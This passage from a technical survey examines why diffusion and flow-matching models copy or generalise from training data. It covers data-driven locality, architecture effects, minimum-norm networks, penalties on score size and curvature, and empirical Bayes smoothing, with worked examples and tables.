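The calibration leaves a question open. The U-Net's architecture allows a pixel to depend on the whole image, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why the network uses small patches. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that the reason is the correlation between neighbouring pixels. They show that the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, has similar locality although it has no convolutional structure. For centred data with covariance $C$ and noise level $\sigma$, it is

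$$D(x)=C\,(C+\sigma^2I)^{-1}x .$$

Two pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 illustrate the effect. Their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are independent and have variances 1.9 and 0.1. The filter multiplies each by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is its variance. At $\sigma=1$ these factors are 0.66 and 0.09, so the estimate of the first pixel is 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. At $\sigma=0.1$ the two coefficients are 0.95 and 0.04. Without correlation, the neighbour's coefficient would be zero at every noise level. A denoiser should therefore use other pixels when the noise is high and rely mostly on the pixel itself when it is low, which agrees with the shrinking patches.

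Lukoianov and colleagues also edited the pixel statistics of a training set in ways too small to see. This made the trained network's output depend on distant pixels in patterns they had chosen. An explanation based on architecture alone would not predict this result.

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models* reports that the plain Wiener filter matched a trained network's images better than recent formulas derived from the empirical denoiser, including Kamb and Ganguli's. Replacing the square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions derived from the data gave the best match. But a close match in pixel values can be misleading. The Wiener filter is linear and generates only samples from a Gaussian, so it can reproduce the broad shapes and colours of a picture but not the sharp detail that makes it realistic.

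*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) puts these formulas into one framework. In each formula, a pixel either counts fully in the comparison with training images or not at all. Niedoba and colleagues let each pixel's weight vary continuously and fitted the weights to a trained network. This reduced the error of all three formulas they tested, most at intermediate noise levels. Trained networks therefore seem to use regions with soft edges, as the Wiener filter does.

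What a network generates depends on its architecture as well as its training data. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 celebrity portraits. The standard network, which reduces the resolution three times before restoring it, generated fairly realistic new faces. Adding a fourth reduction, which widens the region that can influence each pixel, made the network mostly copy its training images. With only two reductions, the faces were badly distorted. A version with fewer channels but the same size of region as the standard network generated blurred faces, so the size of the region isn't the only thing that matters.

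The effect of architecture is difficult to isolate in such experiments, so Marion and Wu used only U-Nets. A fourth reduction normally adds parameters, and larger networks memorise sooner, so some of the copying may reflect the speed of learning. The distorted and blurred faces are harder to explain this way. Song, Kim and colleagues also found that, on ImageNet, networks with more convolution had a better FID than transformers at the same training loss, although transformers reached a low loss with much less computation.

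The two explanations are compatible. Correlations in the data determine which pixels are useful for denoising, and the architecture affects how closely the network can follow those correlations and what it does elsewhere.

### A network whose samples can be calculated

The learned function has an exact formula for one kind of small network. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* (Zeno, Manor and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons that fit the training data perfectly at low noise. Each network returns the training point $x^{(n)}$ for every input within a distance $r$ of it, where $r$ is proportional to $\sigma$. Many networks do this, and the paper analyses one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

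Start with two training points, one at the origin and one at distance $L$ from it. If $z$ is the input's coordinate along the line from the first to the second, this minimum-norm network returns

$$h(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le r\\[2pt] \dfrac{L\,(z-r)}{L-2r} & r<z<L-r\\[4pt] L & z\ge L-r .\end{cases}$$

Between the two training points, the network's output rises along a straight ramp that fills almost the whole gap at low noise, whereas the empirical denoiser switches from one point to the other within a distance proportional to $\sigma^2$.

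The ramp lets the sampler stop between training points. With time measured by $s=-\ln\sigma$, the sampling equation is $dz/ds=h-z$, as for the empirical score. On the ramp, $z=h+r(1-2h/L)$. If $h$ stays constant while $r$ shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$, then $dz/ds=-r(1-2h/L)$, which equals $h-z$. The sampler therefore moves in a straight line to the network's first output. With $L=1$, a sampler at $z=0.6$ when $r=0.2$ ends at $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$, whereas the exact empirical score would take it to the training point at 1.

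Adding a third training point gives the set $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The last two points lie in orthogonal directions, so the minimum-norm network applies $h$ to each coordinate separately. The table compares the endpoints for three positions at $r=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.1$.

| Position | Endpoint with the empirical score | Endpoint with the minimum-norm network |
|---|---|---|
| $(-0.1,\ 1.2)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
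| $(1.1,\ 0.95)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $(0.6,\ -0.3)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0.67,0)$ |

The first sample is a copy of a training point, the second is the sum of two training points, and the third lies on an edge of the square between two training points. Both denoisers fit the training data perfectly near the three points, so the new samples come entirely from the network's behaviour away from those points.

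Zeno and colleagues use a low-noise approximation of the score to prove that, for any number of orthogonal training points, the sampler ends on the boundary of a box, either at a corner or elsewhere. The corners are sums of training points. With 30 orthogonal points and the origin, the box has about a billion corners, of which only 31 are training points.

Experiments tested the theory with trained networks in 30 dimensions, starting from high noise, where the theory doesn't apply. The early steps pulled samples towards the mean of the data, so training points were the most common endpoints. Many samples still ended at sums of training points or elsewhere on the boundary, and copying became less frequent as the number of training points grew.

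These samples are new but can be unrealistic. For example, the sum of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Zeno and colleagues suggest that deeper networks could combine objects or other features instead of pixels, but their theory covers only networks with one hidden layer. It also assumes that the network returns the training point for every input in a ball around each training point, although noised images in high dimensions lie near the ball's surface.

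The sums also depend on keeping the weights small. When Zeno and colleagues trained the networks with the ordinary Adam optimiser, samples ended only at training points or elsewhere on the boundary of the box. Sums appeared again when they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step.

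## Can a penalty in the training loss prevent copying?

Weight decay penalises a network's parameters, so it changes the learned function only indirectly. A developer can also penalise the function itself, for example by adding the squared size of the score to the training loss. The minimiser of the new loss has an explicit formula, as the empirical score does, so we can calculate where the sampler ends.

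### An ill-posed problem

An inverse problem is one of inferring a cause from its effects, such as a sharp photograph from a blurred one. Baptista and colleagues treat score learning as an inverse problem in which the unknown is the population score and the data are $N$ samples from the population. A problem is well-posed in Hadamard's sense if a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data, and ill-posed otherwise.

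At any time before the end of sampling, the empirical loss has exactly one minimiser. Ruthotto and Treister point out that this minimiser becomes more sensitive to the data as sampling nears its end. Near a training point $x^{(i)}$, the empirical velocity in flow matching is approximately $(x^{(i)}-x)/(1-t)$, so moving the training point by a small distance $\varepsilon$ changes the velocity by $\varepsilon/(1-t)$. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, the change is 0.01 at $t=0.9$ and 10 at $t=0.9999$. The sensitivity is therefore bounded at each fixed time before the end, but no single bound holds for all such times.

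They also compare training to solving an ill-posed problem with an iterative method, where successive estimates often approach the true solution at first and later move away from it. Networks that generate good images first and copies later behave in much the same way.

The classical remedy is Tikhonov regularisation, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the solution or of its derivatives. The choice between size and derivatives matters a great deal here.

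### Penalising the size of the score

Baptista and colleagues add a penalty with a weight $\Gamma(t)$, a positive definite matrix that may change with time. Up to a constant, the regularised loss on the training data is

$$J_{\text{reg}}(s)=\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\big|s(x,t)-s^N(x,t)\big|^2+s(x,t)^{\!\top}\Gamma(t)\,s(x,t)\Big]dt ,$$

where $x$ follows the noised training set. As before, if $s$ may be any function, one can minimise separately at each point and time. Setting the derivative of the bracket to zero gives $(s-s^N)+\Gamma s=0$, and therefore

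$$s_{\text{reg}}(x,t)=\big(I+\Gamma(t)\big)^{-1}s^N(x,t).$$

The penalised solution is the empirical score multiplied by a matrix that depends only on time. If $\Gamma = \gamma I$, the penalty leaves the score's direction unchanged everywhere and multiplies its length by $1/(1+\gamma)$.

A penalty with constant $\gamma$ does not prevent copying. Close to a training point, the empirical score makes the sampler's distance $r$ from that point shrink in proportion to $\sigma$. With the penalty, $d\ln r/d\ln\sigma$ falls from 1 to $1/(1+\gamma)$, so $r$ shrinks like $\sigma^{1/(1+\gamma)}$. For $\gamma=1$ this is $\sqrt\sigma$, which still tends to zero, so the sampler reaches the training point, but more slowly.

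The penalty must therefore grow as the noise disappears. Near a training point the empirical score is approximately $-(x-x^{(n)})/\sigma^2$, so the penalised score is $-(x-x^{(n)})/(\sigma^2+\gamma\sigma^2)$. It stays bounded only if $\gamma\sigma^2$ does not tend to zero, which requires $\gamma$ to grow at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. (Slower growth, such as $c/\sigma$, would be enough to keep the sampler from reaching the training point, but the score would still become infinite.) With $\Gamma(t)=\frac{c}{\sigma^2(t)}I$ for a constant $c>0$, the penalised score is

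$$s_{\text{reg}}(x,t)=\frac{m(t)\sum_n w_n(x,t)\,x^{(n)}-x}{\sigma^2(t)+c}.$$

Baptista notes that under the variance-exploding schedule this tends to $-(x-x^{(n)})/c$ near a training point. In the example with training points at $-2$, $0$ and $3$, the empirical score at $x=1$ is about $-3.97$ at $\sigma=0.5$ and about $-400$ at $\sigma=0.05$. With $c=0.01$ the values become $-3.82$ and $-80$, and the score's magnitude stays below $100$ as $\sigma$ falls to zero.

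This penalty is easy to add to a training program. With the usual weighting $\lambda=\sigma^2$, the factors of $\sigma^2$ cancel and the extra term in the loss is $c\,|s(x,t)|^2$ at every noise level. The penalised minimiser predicts $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+c)$ times the noise that the unpenalised one predicts. With $c=0.01$, this is half the noise at $\sigma=0.1$ and about 1% at $\sigma=0.01$. The sampler then leaves most of the remaining noise in the picture.

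### How far the sampler still moves

Under the variance-exploding schedule, the sampling ODE with the penalised score is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{g(t)}{2(\sigma^2(t)+c)}\big(x-x_N(x,t)\big),$$

where $x_N$ is again the weighted average of the training points. Baptista and colleagues now measure time by $s=-\frac12\ln(\sigma^2(t)+c)$ instead of $-\ln\sigma(t)$. The equation takes the same form as in the proof of their limit theorem, $dy/ds=-(y-y_N)$, but $s$ no longer runs to infinity. It stops at $-\frac12\ln c$, when the noise level reaches zero.

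The weights in $y_N$ still depend on the actual noise level $\sigma$, so they still concentrate on a single training point. From then on, the distance to that point shrinks like $e^{-s}$, but only for a limited time. If the weights collapse at noise level $\sigma_*$, the remaining rescaled time is $\frac12\ln\frac{c+\sigma_*^2}{c}$, and the distance shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+\sigma_*^2}} .$$

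The table gives this factor for $\sigma_*=0.3$. In the last column, the sampler is 0.4 from the training point when the weights collapse, which is a typical distance for two-dimensional noise at this level.

| $c$ | Rescaled time at the end of sampling | Remaining fraction of the distance | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 5.76 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.03 | 0.013 |
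| 0.001 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.29 |

For small $c$, the factor is close to $\sqrt c/\sigma_*$, about the same as if the unpenalised sampler had stopped at noise level $\sqrt c$. Each sample is still a training point plus scaled-down residual noise, so a generated photograph would look like a grainy copy of a training photograph.

### Experiments in the plane

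Baptista and colleagues tested the penalty on the 20 Gaussian training points they had used to illustrate the limit theorem. With the exact penalised score, all 100 generated samples lay on training points for $c=0.0001$, but not for $c=0.01$ or $c=0.1$. In a larger test of 1,000 samples, all ended within 0.01 of a training point for $c$ up to 0.00001, and most stayed far away for $c$ of at least 0.01. This agrees with the table, where the final distance falls below 0.01 between $c=0.0001$ and $c=0.00001$.

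Larger values of $c$ also distort the distribution, even with unlimited data. Suppose we multiply the exact population score of a standard Gaussian by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+c)$ and start sampling from the correct noised distribution at $\sigma(T)\approx2$, as in these experiments. Integrating the sampling ODE then gives samples with a standard deviation of 1.02 for $c=0.01$, 1.12 for $c=0.1$ and 1.49 for $c=1$, instead of the correct value of 1. In this example, $c=0.01$ avoids exact copies and barely changes the overall spread. A Gaussian is a favourable case, because a little extra noise hardly changes it but would spoil a picture.

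The same penalty also reduced copying when Baptista and colleagues trained networks with $c=0.001$, $0.01$ and $0.1$, this time under the variance-preserving schedule. The smaller $c$ was, the more closely the generated samples gathered around the training points. At the one position away from the data where they measured it, the size of the learned score also followed the steep rise of the empirical score more closely for smaller $c$ as $t$ approached zero.

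They see the penalty as a complement to early stopping and small networks, which had a similar effect on the same data. A developer often can't tell in advance when to stop training or how small to make the network, whereas a formula gives the effect of $c$ on the minimiser. The developer still has to choose $c$, however, and the experiments give no rule for this. In a talk in March 2026, Baptista named penalties that adapt to the data as future work.

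### Predicting the score or the noise

A developer can also limit the growth of the score by choosing what the network predicts. With the weighting $\lambda=\sigma^2$, predicting the score $s$ and predicting the noise through $\tilde s=\sigma s$ have the same minimiser, so the extra copying that Baptista and colleagues found with noise prediction must come from which functions each network learns easily.

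Suppose the learned score never exceeds size $S$. Under the variance-exploding schedule, the sampling ODE is $dx/d\sigma=-\sigma s$, so the sampler moves at most $S\sigma_*^2/2$ between noise level $\sigma_*$ and zero. To remove the noise, which has size $\sigma_*\sqrt d$, it needs $S\ge2\sqrt d/\sigma_*$. For $d=2$, this bound is 283 at $\sigma_*=0.01$ and 2,828 at $\sigma_*=0.001$. A network that predicts the score has to output values this large. For a network that predicts the noise, the equation is $dx/d\sigma=-\tilde s$, and an output of size $\sqrt d$ is enough at every noise level.

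Baptista and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Noise prediction is easier to train. It also allows an unbounded score, which can be correct if the population lies on a low-dimensional surface, since the sampler then has to remove all noise perpendicular to that surface. The true score is usually bounded when the data fill the space with a smooth density, and in that case they recommend predicting the score directly. Photographs are probably closer to the low-dimensional case. Baptista and colleagues used noise prediction in their own experiment with images of white squares.

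### The objection to penalising size

Ruthotto and Treister object that a penalty on size treats every position separately. The minimiser at $x$ depends only on the empirical solution at $x$, so the penalty shortens the vector there without changing its direction. It cannot spread information about the population from a training point to the space around it.

In flow matching, a penalty on the size of the velocity also pulls it towards the wrong value, zero. At the end of sampling, the position $x$ almost determines the data point $y$, while the noise $z$ can still take any value and averages to zero. The population velocity, the average of $y-z$, therefore tends to $x$ wherever the density is continuous and positive. For diffusion models, a score of zero would leave a variance-exploding sampler at its starting point.

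They work out the penalty for a version that integrates the squared velocity over a whole box around the data, instead of averaging it over the noised training data as Baptista and colleagues do. Write $\rho_N(x,t)$ for the density of the noised training set and $\lambda(t)$ for the weight of the penalty. The minimiser is then

$$v(x,t)=\frac{\rho_N(x,t)}{\rho_N(x,t)+\lambda(t)}\;v_N(x,t).$$

Late in sampling, $\rho_N$ grows in proportion to $(1-t)^{-D}$ close to the training points, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, and the factor in front of $v_N$ tends to one. A penalty with bounded weight therefore loses its effect near the training points, where copying happens. Between the training points, where $\rho_N$ is zero, the velocity is also zero.

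If $\lambda(t)$ grows like $(1-t)^{-D}$, the velocity stays bounded. But the bound is small only if the weight is large, and then the samples hardly move from the initial noise. If $\lambda(t)$ grows more slowly, the penalty does not make the problem stable, because moving a single training point any distance, however small, still changes the field near the end of sampling by at least about $\sqrt{D/N}$, averaged over the noised training data.

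Ruthotto and Treister do not prove that trajectories of the size-penalised velocity end at training points. Their formula also does not apply directly to the penalty of Baptista and colleagues, which is weighted by the density and grows as $1/\sigma^2$. That penalty keeps samples away from the training points, as the two-dimensional experiments confirm. The more general part of the objection applies to both versions, because each is minimised separately at every position.

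### Penalising derivatives

Ruthotto and Treister propose to penalise how sharply the velocity varies in space. At each time $t$, their regularised velocity minimises

$$F_t(v)=\tfrac12\|v-v_N\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda(t)}2\int_\Omega|\nabla^kv(x)|^2\,dx ,$$

where the first norm is an average over the noised training data and $\nabla^kv$ collects all derivatives of order $k$. The region $\Omega$ is a box that contains the data, and the starting noise is a Gaussian restricted to this box. With $k=0$, this is the penalty on size. With $k=1$ it penalises slopes, and with $k=2$ it penalises curvature.

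The minimiser satisfies

$$\big(\rho_N+\lambda(-\Delta)^k\big)v=\rho_N v_N ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian. Late in sampling the noised training data occupy small separate boxes, and $\rho_N$ is zero in the gaps between them. In one dimension, the equation in a gap reduces to $v''=0$ for $k=1$ and $v''''=0$ for $k=2$. The velocity therefore crosses the gap along a straight line or a cubic curve that joins the values on both sides. Each training point now influences the velocity around it. Statisticians have long used the same idea to draw smooth curves through noisy measurements, under the name of smoothing splines.

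The penalty on curvature has another advantage. It is zero for any velocity that is a constant plus a linear function of position, and the limit of the population velocity, $v=x$, has this form. Even a very strong penalty can therefore leave the correct velocity at the end of sampling unchanged. A penalty on slopes is zero only for constant velocities.

### Why the order must exceed half the dimension

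For a model to copy, its velocity has to change abruptly near each training point. At late times, the noised versions of $x^{(i)}$ fill a box whose width is proportional to $\epsilon=1-t$. The empirical velocity at $x=tx^{(i)}+(1-t)z$ is $x^{(i)}-z$. As $x$ crosses the box, $z$ runs through all possible noise values, so the velocity changes by an amount that doesn't shrink with $\epsilon$.

The cost of such a change follows from its scale. A bump of height one and width $\epsilon$ has $k$-th derivatives of order $\epsilon^{-k}$. Squaring them and integrating over a volume of order $\epsilon^D$ gives a penalty of order

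$$\epsilon^{-2k}\cdot\epsilon^D=\epsilon^{D-2k}.$$

The table evaluates this for $\epsilon=0.01$.

| Dimension $D$ | Size, $k=0$ | Slope, $k=1$ | Curvature, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10 | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{-16}$ | $10^{-12}$ |

If $2k>D$, the penalty for copying grows without limit as $\epsilon\to0$. Ruthotto and Treister make this rigorous for any penalty whose weight stays above a positive constant. In this case, a field with bounded values and a bounded penalty must be continuous, with a fixed limit on how much it can vary over a short distance. Over a box of width proportional to $1-t$, the regularised velocity can therefore vary by at most a constant times $(1-t)^\nu$, for any $\nu$ with $0<\nu\le1$ and $\nu<k-D/2$. The empirical velocity varies by a fixed amount over the same box, so the regularised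 velocity cannot match it.

The same property makes the problem stable up to the final time. If two training sets lie at Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ (which uses the average distance moved instead of the root-mean-square), their regularised velocities differ at every time by at most a constant times $W_1^\nu$. The factor $1/(1-t)$ does not appear because the proof compares the two training losses without using $v_N$. With the curvature penalty, $\nu=1$ in one dimension, while $\nu$ can be any value below 1 in two dimensions and any value below $1/2$ in three.

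The theorems also require the training points to be in general position, which means that no nonzero polynomial of degree less than $k$ vanishes at all of them. The penalty is zero for every polynomial of degree less than $k$, so only the data can determine that part of the velocity. For $k=2$, the points must not all lie in one hyperplane, which takes at least $D+1$ points. A single training point fails this condition, and the velocity $(x^{(1)}-x)/(1-t)$ then fits the data perfectly with zero penalty and takes every sample to that point.

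Under these conditions, the regularised velocity converges to a fixed, bounded field as $t\to1$. For the curvature penalty, this limit is $v=x$ if the noise is centred, regardless of the training points and the weight. The theorems cover only the velocity. Ruthotto and Treister list as open problems whether the distribution of the samples also depends continuously on the data and whether it converges to the population distribution as $N$ grows.

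If $2k<D$ and the weight is bounded, the penalty does not prevent copying, and the minimiser of $F_t$ approaches the copying field $v_N$ as $t\to1$. To prove this, Ruthotto and Treister build a velocity that equals $v_N$ on each of the small boxes and falls to zero just outside them. It fits the noised training data perfectly, and the penalty on its narrow spikes is at most a constant times $N\lambda(t)(1-t)^{D-2k}$, which tends to zero because $D>2k$. The minimiser's objective value can be no larger, so its misfit to $v_N$ also tends to zero.

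When $2k=D$, neither argument works. The penalty of the constructed velocity no longer tends to zero, so the construction does not show that the minimiser approaches the copying field. A bounded penalty also no longer guarantees a continuous velocity, so the stability proof fails. It is therefore undecided whether the slope penalty prevents copying in two dimensions, or the curvature penalty in four.

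### Tests against kernel density estimates

To test the penalty without a neural network, Ruthotto and Treister represented the velocity by cubic splines, which are piecewise cubic functions on a grid. The regularised problem at each time is then a linear system that a computer can solve almost exactly, so any success can't be due to early stopping or the choice of network. Using splines also limits the method to very low dimensions.

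They used two distributions in one dimension and four in two dimensions, with five training sets each of 100, 1,000 and 3,000 points. They chose the weight $\lambda$ separately at each of 49 times by a hold-out rule. For each candidate weight, they fitted the velocity to 80% of the training points and computed the flow matching loss on the other 20%. They kept the weight with the lowest loss and refitted the velocity to all the training points. This rule doesn't require knowing the population.

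The baselines were kernel density estimates with a carefully chosen bandwidth. For each distribution, the table shows the bandwidth rule with the lowest average error. Ruthotto and Treister chose this rule using the true density, which favours the kernel estimates. The error is the total variation distance to the population, which equals one for a model that copies.

| Population | Curvature penalty, $N=100$ | Kernel estimate, $N=100$ | Curvature penalty, $N=3{,}000$ | Kernel estimate, $N=3{,}000$ |
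|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three smooth peaks (1D) | 0.134 | 0.118 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Broad and sharp peak (1D) | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Noisy circle (2D) | 0.189 | 0.272 | 0.054 | 0.089 |
| Checkerboard (2D) | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.162 | 0.161 |
| Two spirals (2D) | 0.572 | 0.545 | 0.136 | 0.186 |
| Eight Gaussians (2D) | 0.267 | 0.252 | 0.084 | 0.079 |

The regularised flow had a 23 to 39% lower error than the kernel estimate on the two populations that lie close to a curve, the noisy circle at every size and the spirals with at least 1,000 points. In all other cases its error was at most 14% higher. So the flow learns the population, and in most of these cases it does about as well as kernel estimation, which statisticians have used for decades. A method that starts with the right assumptions can do much better. On the eight Gaussians, a fitted mixture of eight Gaussians reached an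 error of 0.047 with 3,000 points.

A coarse grid can also prevent copying, in the same way as a network that is too small. Ruthotto and Treister therefore refined the grid and repeated the experiment. The table shows the error on the noisy circle with 1,000 training points.

| Grid cells per axis | No penalty | Size, $k=0$ | Slope, $k=1$ | Curvature, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.377 | 0.306 | 0.134 | 0.085 |
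| 128 | 0.721 | 0.523 | 0.143 | 0.084 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.734 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| 512 | 0.997 | 0.883 | 0.142 | 0.085 |

Without a penalty, the model looks moderately good on a coarse grid but fails completely on a fine one. The size penalty only delays this failure. With the curvature penalty, the error hardly changes as the grid gets finer, so the penalty, not the grid, must be responsible for the result. With the slope penalty, the error grew by up to 14% between 64 and 256 cells on the four two-dimensional populations, which doesn't settle whether copying would eventually return.

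With at least 1,000 points, the curvature penalty was the most accurate of the three on every population, and it beat the slope penalty in 57 of 60 training sets. The size penalty was always the worst. In two dimensions, it produced isolated peaks 13 to 140 times as high as the true density's maximum. In the example with three peaks, the hold-out rule gave it an extremely large weight at late times, which stopped the samples from moving. These tests used Ruthotto and Treister's version of the size penalty, so they do not measure how well the density-weighted version of Baptista and colleagues would do.

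The experiments on stability show the largest differences. Ruthotto and Treister took 100 training points from the distribution with three peaks, which lies between $-1$ and 1, and moved each point by 0.0001 in a random direction. The distribution generated by the empirical velocity changed by 0.98 in total variation, almost the maximum. With the weights held fixed, it changed by about 0.03 with the size penalty and about 0.00016 with the curvature penalty. In one dimension, when they made the grid four times as fine, the change grew five- to ninefold with the size penalty but stayed the same with the curvature penalty.

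Letting the penalty's weight vary over time helped in two dimensions but made little difference in one. In two dimensions, using a constant weight instead, also chosen by hold-out, raised the error of the curvature penalty by 3 to 38%. On the noisy circle, the weights chosen by hold-out were mostly much smaller early in sampling than late, so a constant weight smooths either too much at the start or too little at the end.

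### Images have thousands of dimensions

A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has $D=4096$, so the condition $2k>D$ requires derivatives of order 2,049 or higher, which nobody can compute for an image network in practice. The theorems count every pixel as a dimension, even if the images lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

General position becomes just as hard to satisfy, because it requires at least as many training points as there are independent polynomials of degree less than $k$. In ten dimensions, where $k$ must be at least 6, that number is 3,003. For the 64 by 64 images it is more than $10^{1690}$. A small additional penalty on the size of the velocity removes this requirement, and Ruthotto and Treister used one with a weight of $10^{-8}$ in their experiments. The grid is also an obstacle, because with 128 cells per axis it has 16,384 cells in two dimensions and about $10^{21}$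 in ten.

For higher dimensions, Ruthotto and Treister suggest keeping the order $k$ low and increasing the penalty's weight $\lambda(t)$ over the course of sampling instead. If the weight grows at least as fast as $(1-t)^{2k-D}$, the spikes that bring back the copying field no longer have a small penalty. Their theorems do not establish whether this is enough to prevent copying. The method could be practical in five or ten dimensions, but not for images. With $k=2$ and 64 by 64 images, the weight would have to grow by a factor of more than $10^{1231}$ each time the remaining time halves.

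In five or more dimensions, a curvature penalty with a bounded weight does not prevent the copying field. This result concerns the exact minimiser over all functions, in the limit $t\to1$ for a fixed training set. A network whose training stops early may never learn the minimiser's narrow spikes, and a curvature penalty might delay them further. Ruthotto and Treister leave open whether the stability they proved holds for a trained network. An experiment would have to separate the penalty's effect from the effects of early stopping and the network itself. That is hard on large datasets, where networks rarely copy even without a penalty, so small training sets that a network normally memorises would make a better test.

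Baptista and colleagues propose another smoothness penalty for models that generate images from captions. The exact solution is undefined for new captions, so they would penalise how abruptly the score changes with the caption, at a fixed noisy image and noise level. The score for one caption would then depend on the images of similar captions, which it never does in the exact solution. They have not yet tested this penalty.

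## Does smoothing the exact solution produce new samples?

One can also change the formula for the empirical score by hand, rather than penalise the loss, and sample from the result without training a network. Early stopping and network design then have no effect, so any new samples must be due to the change in the formula.

### Stopping sampling early

The simplest change is to leave the score unchanged and stop the sampling ODE at a time $\delta$ when the noise level is still small but positive. If the starting points follow the distribution of the noised training set at the initial time, the samples at $\delta$ follow its distribution at $\delta$. Dividing these samples by $m(\delta)$ gives draws from a Gaussian kernel density estimate of the training data with bandwidth $\rho=\sigma(\delta)/m(\delta)$. Each rescaled sample is therefore a training point plus Gaussian noise of standard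 deviation $\rho$.

This is exact in flow matching. For diffusion models, where the starting Gaussian is only approximately right, Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, bound the resulting difference for $m(t)=e^{-t}$. If no training point is farther than $d$ from the origin, the total variation distance between the samples and the kernel density estimate with bandwidth $\sigma(\delta)$ is at most

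$$\frac d2\big(e^{-T}+\sqrt\delta\big).$$

The first term comes from the starting Gaussian, and the second from the slight shrinkage of the training points at time $\delta$. If the starting Gaussian is poorly matched, sampling still produces noisy training points, but some appear too often, as Liu and Zuazua showed for sampling run to the end.

Li and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 samples from the exact score with training images with added noise, and both sets were grainy copies. Stopping earlier increases the distance to the training image only by leaving more noise in the picture. By the pixel measure and 0.15 threshold that Carlini and colleagues used in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, nearly every sample would count as a copy until $\rho$ approached 0.15.

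### A small score error does not rule out copying

Many theorems about diffusion models show that if the learned score is close to the population score, the samples nearly follow the population distribution. In the version that Li and colleagues use, the total variation distance between the samples and the noised population at time $\delta$ is at most a constant times $\varepsilon+\sqrt d\,e^{-T}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error of the score, averaged over the noised population and over times between $\delta$ and $T$.

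The theorem holds for any score that is accurate enough, so Li and colleagues apply it to the empirical score. This score replaces an average over the population with an average over $N$ draws, so its squared error falls like $1/N$ (their simulation with a two-dimensional Gaussian confirmed this). For a Gaussian population, the error is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\tau$ if, for some constant $C$,

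$$N\ \ge\ \frac{C\,d}{\tau\,\varepsilon^2\,(2\delta)^{(d+4)/2}} .$$

With enough data, the theorem therefore guarantees that the empirical score generates nearly the right distribution, even though each sample is a training point plus noise. A small score error does not prove that a model generates anything new, and Li and colleagues conclude that the theory needs other criteria.

The example is less paradoxical than it sounds because it requires so much data. For $\delta=0.01$, the factor $(2\delta)^{-(d+4)/2}$ is 125,000 in two dimensions, about $8\times10^{11}$ in ten, and about $10^{2613}$ for images the size of CIFAR-10's. A small total variation distance also means that fresh draws from the noised population lie within any given distance of the training set about as often as the model's samples do. The training set must then be so dense that even a new sample would almost certainly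 be close to it. For a real image dataset, the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the empirical score. The score error measures only fidelity, so a developer has to measure novelty separately.

### A floor under the density

The score is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so it can be very large where the density is tiny. The empirical Bayes estimator prevents this by replacing small densities in the denominator with a constant $c>0$:

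$$s_{\text{eb}}(x,t)=\frac{\nabla p^N(x,t)}{\max\big(p^N(x,t),\,c\big)} ,$$

where $p^N$ is the density of the noised training set. Where $p^N$ exceeds $c$, this is the ordinary empirical score. Elsewhere it has the same direction but is weaker by the factor $p^N/c$.

Baptista and colleagues tested the estimator on their 20 Gaussian points in the plane, with $c=0.01$, $0.1$ and $1$. Fewer samples collapsed onto the training points as $c$ increased. Their implementation applies the floor to the sum of the exponentials $e^{-|x-x^{(n)}|^2/2\sigma^2}$, without the normalising factor of the Gaussian density.

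A rough calculation for an isolated training point explains the effect. At a distance of $u\sigma$ from the point, the sum is about $e^{-u^2/2}$. If this exceeds $c$, the score is unchanged, the distance shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$, and $u$ stays the same until the sampler reaches the training point. If it is below $c$, the distance shrinks more slowly than $\sigma$, so $u$ grows, the score weakens further, and the sampler stops before reaching the point. In two dimensions, Gaussian noise puts a fraction $c$ of the samples in the second group, so about 1% of samples should avoid copying the training point at $c=0.01$, 10% at $c=0.1$ and all of them at $c=1$. The floor leaves these samples wherever the score became too weak, rather than moving them towards likely new positions.

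The estimator has a theory of consistency, which the penalty on the size of the score lacks. *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) uses it to estimate the population score from training data smoothed with Gaussian noise of variance $h$. The squared error has one part of order $1/(Nh^{1+d/2})$, from having finitely many samples, and another of order $h$, from the smoothing. Balancing them gives

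$$h=N^{-2/(d+4)},$$

and the error is of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors. The theory assumes a smooth population score, which rules out data on a thin surface, and the rate depends on the full dimension $d$. Halving the error takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions, 128 times in ten and about $10^{463}$ times for CIFAR-10. The guarantee is also a bound on the score error, which does not exclude copying at any particular $N$. Baptista and colleagues add a practical objection: the sampler has to evaluate the whole mixture of $N$ Gaussians at every step.

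### Averages of nearby training points

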